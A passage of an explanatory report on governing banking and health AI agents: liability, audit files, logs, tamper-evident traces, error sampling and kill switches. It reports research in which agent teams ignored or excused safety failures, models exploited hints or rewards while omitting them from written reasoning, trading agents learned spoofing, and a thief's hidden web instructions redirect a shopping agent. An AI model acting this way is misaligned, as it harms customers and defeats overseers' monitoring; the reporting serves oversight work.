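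The objection is weaker for a senior manager, because she can delay the launch, hire more reviewers or remove the agent's power to refuse claims. If the board overrules her on all three, the objection applies to her too. A bank should name the person who controls the budget and the limits, and reviewers should answer only for cases they had time to judge.

### When several companies built the agent

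Suppose a supplier trains a general model, a software company fine-tunes it on old disputes, and a bank deploys it as an agent that then rejects valid claims. The fault might lie in the original model, the old disputes or the bank's instructions, and nobody can tell which by looking at the weights.

The customer can complain to the bank without working out who was at fault. The bank can then try to recover its losses from the software company, which can try to recover from the model's supplier. Each step depends on a contract, and suppliers often cap what they will pay. Legal responsibility may therefore stay with the bank even when the software company made the mistake. The bank will at least need the fine-tuning company to keep its data and test results, because without them the bank will have little evidence for a claim.

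Members of the Bank of England's consortium warned that dependence on the same few suppliers could cause failures at many firms at once. If one supplier's update caused wrongful refusals at ten banks, a senior manager at each might have to explain a change that none of them chose. Under the British test, each could still be asked why they had no agreement with the supplier on notice of updates and no tests of their own.

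In the EU, health agents will also fall under a new Product Liability Directive, which counts software as a product and covers products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. A patient injured by a defective agent can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. Manufacturers also include any company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it, which could include a firm that fine-tunes a model. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so someone wrongly refused $180 could not use it to claim the money.

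### When the agent belongs to the customer

Customers can also have their own agents. Suppose the customer from the card dispute gives a shopping agent her bank password and asks it to buy a $90 printer. The agent misreads the page and buys one for $900. Most US states have a law that lets software form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did, so the order may well bind her.

The customer could ask her bank for the money back, but Regulation E treats a payment as unauthorised only if someone else made it without actual authority. Even then, a payment generally doesn't count as unauthorised if it was made by a person to whom she gave her card or password, unless she had told the bank that this person may no longer use it. Under the regulation, a "person" is an individual or an organisation. Software is neither, but the company that runs the agent may count as a person to whom she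 gave access. If it does, she bears the loss unless the shop or that company refunds her.

Fraud makes the question harder. The official commentary counts a payment as unauthorised when a criminal got the customer's password from her by fraud. But a thief who hides instructions in a web page can trick her agent into paying him without ever having the password. The customer did not authorise that payment in any ordinary sense, although she did choose to give the agent access. The regulation was not written with such cases in mind, and a court could reasonably decide either way.

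Banks commonly forbid customers to share their passwords, and some block automated log-ins. They have good reason to, because a customer's agent can look exactly like a thief's program. But a bank can also use security as an excuse to keep out a service that compares its savings rates with a competitor's. A ban may justify cutting off an agent, but the bank can't use its terms to raise a customer's liability above the limits in Regulation E.

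Britain's open banking rules offer a better model. A licensed company can start a payment with the customer's consent without logging in as her. If the payment was unauthorised, the bank refunds her first and can then recover the money from the company if it was at fault. A bank could give customers' agents a separate log-in on similar terms, perhaps limited to named payees and $100 a day. Its records would show whether the customer or the agent made each payment. Such limits would reduce the loss from a mistaken payment, but they would not settle whether the customer had authorised it.

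### Teams of agents

Splitting a job among several agents can weaken responsibility even when one company runs them all. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager agent divided the work among eight others. All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude models.

In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. The test set had 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, so the software had to treat at least 27 patients. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500, so treating only those 27 and discharging the rest would cost $1,445 on average. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would give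 up.

Teams of agents sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' detection rate for sepsis was about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's, so they missed roughly 16 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 or less with the two weakest. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A bank therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent or from a team's results on another task.

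Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who each assume that someone else will help. Agents in teams ran the finished system less often, so they discovered fewer failures. When they found one, they were more likely to ignore it, excuse it or leave it to another agent. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the system, found harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. On the news task, the same explanation consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model.

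Banks use human versions of the remedies that failed. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every agent that it was personally responsible, or requiring agents to escalate concerns to the manager. What worked best was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the job. This combination brought teams back to about the level of a single agent on the sepsis task, but still left one model 8 points short on the news task.

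The study covers only Claude models, and its tasks forced a choice between safety and cost that many jobs don't require. But the same failure could happen in card disputes. One agent reads the complaint, a second gathers evidence, a third pays and a fourth writes to the customer. Each could do its part correctly while the ten-day deadline passes, because none was told to watch it. The bank could put one agent in charge of each case until it closes. But a regulator can't question or fine that agent, so a senior manager still has to answer for the whole team.

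## What records and tests show an auditor that an agent is under control?

An auditor needs records of what the agent did and tests of how often it gets things wrong. No regulator has prescribed a complete set of either for a bank's agents, so a bank has to assemble its own from several rules, most of which do not bind it. Proving that serious errors are rare is the hardest part, because it can take thousands of reviewed cases for each version of the agent.

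### The audit file

Suppose the bank keeps everything about the card-dispute agent in one file. The table shows what the file might contain and the rule or guidance behind each item.

| Item | Contents | Rule or guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory entry and owner | The agent's name, the systems it can reach, the accountable executive | OCC framework |
| Permitted purpose | May credit up to $500; may not refuse a claim | OCC framework |
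| Origin of the fine-tuning data | Which past disputes, who chose them, what they left out | EU AI Act, Article 10 |
| Model version | Identifier of the weights; versions of the instructions and policies | EU AI Act, Annex IV |
| Validation results | Every test, including failed ones, with its date and tester | OCC framework; EU AI Act, Annex IV |
| Change log | What changed, who approved it, which tests they repeated | EU AI Act, Annex IV |
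| Decision traces | One for every message the agent handles | Regulation E; EU AI Act, Article 12 |
| Human overrides | Who reversed the agent, when and why | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 |
| Incidents | What went wrong, whom it affected, how the bank put it right | OCC framework; EU AI Act, Articles 26 and 73 |
| Shutdown test | Date, time taken, what happened to open cases | OCC framework; EU AI Act, Article 14 |

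Few of these rules bind the bank. The OCC's framework, including its pillar on assurance, creates no duties, and the EU articles cover only high-risk systems, which probably excludes the card-dispute agent. That leaves Regulation E, which requires evidence that the bank complied but does not mention decision traces.

Morrison Foerster notes that, under the OCC's framework, a bank's inventory may link an agent's limits to its owner, origin and monitoring arrangements. An auditor can use such an entry to find the agent's other records.

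Firms can easily neglect the record of the fine-tuning data because nobody needs it while the agent works well. Suppose the bank discovers in 2027 that its agent waits for police reports before opening cases. If the record identifies the 4,000 disputes in the training data and the office that handled each, staff can find and remove those where the office waited for a police report. The appliedAI Institute recommends giving each dataset and training run a unique identifier so that a firm can reconstruct how it produced a model.

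A policy document proves little about what staff do. The privacy professionals' association IAPP writes that "an organizational chart is not an oversight control" and would look instead for a named reviewer, her authority, when she must intervene, the escalation route and a record of what happened when the system malfunctioned. It also finds that mid-sized companies often have a retention policy but cannot prove that it covers a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. An auditor can check this in a few minutes by picking a case from last February and asking staff to retrieve its logs while she waits.

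### How long must a firm keep its logs?

The EU AI Act has the most explicit duties on logging. *Article 12*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people notice when the system presents a risk or has been substantially modified. They must also support monitoring by the provider after the sale and by the deployer during use.

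Article 12 lists specific log fields only for remote biometric identification. These include the start and end of each use and the people who checked the match. So a bank with a credit-scoring agent has to work out for itself which events to log.

Providers must keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, according to the rule as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers. The full wording, quoted by the compliance software vendor Cyberday, limits a deployer's duty to logs under its control. A bank whose agent runs on a supplier's servers may therefore hold only the logs its contract entitles it to. Financial institutions must keep the logs with the records that EU financial law already requires, so other retention periods may apply.

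The provider must keep the technical documentation, quality management records and declaration of conformity for ten years after the system goes on the market, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Documentation keeping*, whereas the minimum for logs is six months. This difference could cause trouble in health. If a hospital kept its logs for only the minimum and no other law required more, it could delete in July the log of a patient it treated in January. If her injury came to light in September, nobody could show what the system had done in her case, although the manufacturer could still explain how it worked.

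American record-keeping rules depend on the type of business. A bank must keep evidence of compliance with Regulation E, which covers the card dispute, for two years. Under Regulation B, a lender must keep a consumer's credit application and the information it used to evaluate her for 25 months after notifying her of the decision. The bank must keep both sets of records longer if it learns that it is under investigation. Securities brokers must keep many records for three or six years. They can either store them in a form that nobody can overwrite or keep an audit trail showing each change, who made it and when.

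### A trace of the $180 dispute

Here is a decision trace for the customer's complaint of March 2, shortened to fit a table.

| Part of the trace | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input | Message received 9:14 a.m.; debit card; $180 payment at an electronics shop |
| Versions | Model 7; instructions 12; disputes policy of January 15 |
| First tool call | Transaction history: card used in her home town 40 minutes earlier |
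| Second tool call | Terminal record: magnetic stripe, no PIN |
| Rules applied | Notice of error under Regulation E; amount below $500; account matches the case; no earlier refund |
| Output | Payment unauthorised; agent proposes a $180 credit |
| Action | Payment system posts $180 at 9:17 a.m. |
| Human intervention | None |

The software that runs the tools should write these entries, because a model keeping its own log could omit or invent entries. The entry for the payment should come from the payment system. The full trace also needs the text the agent read, since a link to the disputes policy will lead to the new version once the bank revises it.

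The trace could usefully continue after the payment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) defines a similar record, called "decision–action lineage", that runs from the source data to the effect of the action and any feedback, with an entry for each handoff between agents. Here, the bank would add a refund from the shop or a second complaint from the customer. Without such entries, it would have no way to learn which of its recorded decisions were wrong.

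The bank should also keep traces of messages that led to no action. If the agent misclassifies a complaint as a routine question, the trace may be the only evidence that the bank received a notice of error.

### Detecting a record that someone has altered

Suppose the agent refuses a claim without the employee approval that the bank requires. After the customer complains, a manager quietly adds an approval to the trace. Chained hashes can reveal the change.

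A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. In a chain, the software calculates each record's hash from the record and the hash before it:

hₙ = H(recordₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If the manager edits record 5,000, its hash no longer matches the one that went into record 5,001. She could hide the edit by recalculating every later hash, which takes a computer seconds. To prevent this, the bank can send the latest hash to an outside auditor every evening. With a common hash function, the auditor receives 64 characters and no customer data. If the manager rewrites the chain a week later, her new hashes will not match the ones the auditor holds.

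An auditor also has to compare the traces with independent totals, because a chain cannot show that an entry was true when the software wrote it or that the software recorded every case. If the app received 1,240 messages on Tuesday and the log contains 1,228 traces, someone has to explain the twelve missing traces.

### Why a second run may give a different answer

An auditor who checks a decision by rerunning the case through the same model may get a different answer, even with the stored weights.

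The agent may look up different information the second time, because the customer's transaction history and the bank's policies have changed since March. The bank can avoid this by giving the model the stored results of the original tool calls. Developers also usually have the model choose each text fragment partly at random. They can make it always choose the most probable fragment instead, but the output may still vary.

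The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can affect its result. In single precision, a common number format, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, because the format cannot hold the extra digit. Subtracting 100 million then gives 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. A server handles many users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. The resulting differences are tiny, but when two fragments are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may differ.

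In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent one request to an open model 1,000 times with random choice switched off and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the software so that it always added numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the model ran more slowly. A bank that runs its own model could make the same change, but one that rents a model usually has to accept what the supplier offers.

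The stored trace is therefore the evidence of what happened in March. Reruns can show how stable the decision was. If the agent credits the customer in 20 out of 20 reruns, chance probably played little part. If it refuses her in seven of the 20, the case should have gone to a person.

### The agent's own explanation

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Experiments at Anthropic in 2025 showed why an auditor should be careful about treating this text as the explanation of a decision.

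In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. If a model switched to the hinted answer when given the hint, the hint had probably influenced it, so they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. In a second experiment, they trained a model on tasks that rewarded following a hint to a wrong answer. The model learned to exploit the hints in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six set-ups its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

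Later work was more encouraging about complicated behaviour. In August 2025, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, made the hints so difficult that a model had to work through them step by step to use them. The written reasoning then almost always revealed what the model was doing. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that monitors caught far more misbehaviour when they could read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and answers. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor.

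These results are consistent if a model tends to write down what it needs to work out and leave out influences it can absorb without effort. A card dispute is mostly a simple judgement, so it is closer to the Stanford professor's remark than to METR's difficult hints. All these experiments used models that newer ones have since replaced. Lindsey warns that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so the results may be too optimistic for today's agents.

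An agent's written reasoning is much better at helping an auditor find a problem than rule one out. If the agent writes that a customer is probably lying because of her surname, the bank has a serious problem. If it gives a sensible explanation about her home town instead, that proves very little about why it reached its conclusion. The bank can test the explanation by removing the home-town payment from the stored evidence and running the case again several times to see whether the agent's conclusion changes.

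### How many error-free cases are enough?

Suppose the bank checks 250 of the agent's decisions, chosen at random, and finds no mistakes. If the agent's true error rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)²⁵⁰. The usual standard of 95% confidence rules out any error rate that would make such a clean result less than 5% likely. The limit is therefore where

(1 − p)²⁵⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 1.2%.

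Finding no errors in 250 cases supports only the claim that the error rate is below about 1.2%. At 50,000 disputes a year, the agent could still be making almost 600 mistakes annually.

Dividing 3 by the number of error-free cases gives nearly the same limit. To show that the error rate is below 0.1%, the bank needs about 3,000 cases without an error. If it finds one error, it needs about 4,700 cases in all.

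This calculation holds only if the reviewer notices every mistake and future disputes resemble the ones she checked. If she notices only half of the mistakes, 250 apparently clean cases support a limit no lower than 2.4%. If a new kind of fraud appears in November, a sample from March cannot show how the agent will handle it.

The bank can also fool itself by testing too many versions. Suppose its engineers fine-tune ten candidates, each with a true error rate of 1.2%. Each has a 5% chance of getting through 250 cases without an error, so there is a 40% chance that at least one will. If the bank launches that version and files only its results, the auditor sees a perfect score that came from luck. The file should therefore include failed tests.

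### Rare errors and new versions

Random samples often miss mistakes that are rare but serious. Suppose the agent handles 50,000 disputes a year and credits the wrong person in ten of them. A sample of 250 has about a 5% chance of including at least one of those ten, and a sample of 3,000 has a 46% chance. For a 95% chance, staff would have to review about 13,000 disputes, more than a quarter of the year's total.

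Ordinary software can do better by checking all 50,000 credits and flagging any that went to a different account from the one in the case. For mistakes that software cannot detect, the bank can write test cases likely to cause them, such as a complaint that mentions two customers with the same name. These tests show whether the agent can make the mistake, but not how often it does in real work. Staff can also review a much larger share of the decisions that could do the most harm.

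A material change restarts the count of error-free cases, because the new version may make mistakes that the old one did not. Suppose the bank has reviewed 2,900 error-free cases from the old version and 100 from the new one. It cannot add them together and claim an error rate below 0.1%. The 100 cases from the new version only support a claim that its error rate is below about 3%.

Frequent updates can leave too little time to check each version. If staff review 20 cases a day, they need 150 working days to reach the 3,000 cases required to show an error rate below 0.1%. A bank that retrains its agent every quarter, or about every 63 working days, will have checked only 1,260 cases of each version. Even if the agent made no mistakes, that would only be enough to show an error rate below about 0.24%.

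Stored cases partly get around the problem. The bank can run 3,000 old disputes through the new version overnight, with their original tool results, and have staff look only at the decisions that changed. If 40 changed, two people could review them in a day. This works best when staff have already checked the old decisions, since otherwise they will miss any mistake that both versions make. The bank must also keep these disputes out of its training data.

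### Proving that the off switch works

The OCC and the Federal Reserve now ask banks about AI kill switches in ordinary examinations, according to Tolomia (2026) in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*. They also ask how banks govern their AI and handle risks from suppliers.

The best evidence is a dated record of a real test. Suppose that at 3 p.m. on a quiet Saturday, a bank's duty manager cuts the agent's access to the payment system without warning her staff. The agent's last credit goes through 40 seconds later. The software moves 31 open cases to the staff queue, but nobody has told the weekend team how to issue provisional credits, and one case misses its deadline. The bank learns that it can cut off the agent but that its fallback process fails, which it could not have learned from its written plan.

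Many bankers consider this a weak point. In April 2026, Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) asked 230 US banking professionals which area of AI incident response their institution was least prepared for. Reporting AI failures to regulators was the answer for 38%, while 34% chose kill-switch protocols and the rest chose putting things right for customers or preparing for attacks.

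A Wolters Kluwer (2026) press release overstated this result by treating the 34% as reporting that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place", and an American Banker headline went further: *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*. The survey asked respondents to name the weakest of four areas, not whether their banks had a kill switch or failure reporting. A banker with a well-tested switch might still have chosen kill switches, while one whose bank had neither could choose only one of the two. The true share of banks without a kill switch could therefore be higher or lower than 34%. The answers also came from individuals, some of whom may work for the same bank, and Wolters Kluwer sells compliance services to banks.

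The survey is still a useful guide to where bankers feel exposed. Reporting incidents may worry them because existing rules fit AI failures badly. A US bank must notify its federal regulator within 36 hours of a computer-security incident that seriously disrupts its business. If an agent wrongly refused 2,000 claims while every system ran normally, that would probably not count. Providers of high-risk systems in the EU will have to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, but the card-dispute agent probably falls outside that rule too. The bank should therefore decide in advance which failures it will report and who will be responsible for deciding in each case.

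In the same survey, 35% of respondents said ongoing monitoring and detecting drift was the hardest AI vendor risk to manage, the largest share for any answer. This matters for the change log because a bank cannot record a change that its supplier made without telling it.

### Who should check the file?

The cheapest arrangement is for the firm to report on itself, as Doctronic does every month in Utah. Regular figures can quickly reveal a sudden change. But the firm decides what counts as an error and can report only the errors it finds, so a firm that looks less carefully will report better results.

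Internal auditors can see much more because they work inside the bank and can open any trace. They should choose the cases themselves and report to the board, not to the executive who owns the agent. They still depend on the bank for their jobs, and they may not know enough about language models to challenge the engineers.

An outside auditor can bring that expertise and has less to lose by criticising the bank, though the bank usually pays her and can replace her. The scope of her work matters as much as her independence. If she examines the controls on one day in June, she can confirm that the $500 ceiling existed that day. To show that it worked all year, she needs to test a sample of payments from the whole year and look for periods when someone had switched off the check.

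A supervisor with direct access does not have to rely on a report that the bank commissioned. US bank examiners can already demand a bank's records. The EU's July amendment gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, similar powers over the AI systems it supervises itself. The office can order a company to provide access to a system, explain the system, and retain data and documents. It can also appoint independent auditors to help and fine a company for supplying misleading information. However, an agency can use these powers on only a few companies at a time.

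*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes automating much of this work with four layers of software. The first would run alongside each model, block harmful behaviour within milliseconds and record every intervention in a log that nobody can alter. The second would combine these records across the firm. Regulators would run the third, which would collect anonymised data from many firms, and independent auditors would run the fourth.

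Their example is spoofing, in which a trader places orders she intends to cancel in order to move the price. In earlier simulations, trading agents that sought only profit learned to do this by themselves. If several agents each place part of the pattern, a check on any one of them may find nothing wrong, but software that monitors all the firm's orders could detect it. A regulator's software could do the same across firms. In card disputes, it might detect that refusals had doubled on the same day at ten banks that share a supplier, a pattern no single bank could see.

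Kurshan and colleagues propose a design but have not tested the whole system. They draw on earlier experiments in which a spoofing detector eventually forced a trading model to behave honestly, but only in simulated markets. Anonymised totals would not show that one customer had been wrongly refused, so examiners would still need individual traces. The design would also let regulators send compulsory updates to every firm's controls, so a mistaken update could block legitimate refunds at every bank at once.

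Supervisors could start with a much simpler test, in which an examiner picks 50 case numbers from the payment system's own records and 50 messages that the agent filed as routine questions, then asks for the traces the same afternoon. The bank could not choose which cases she saw, and she would soon learn whether it could find the traces.
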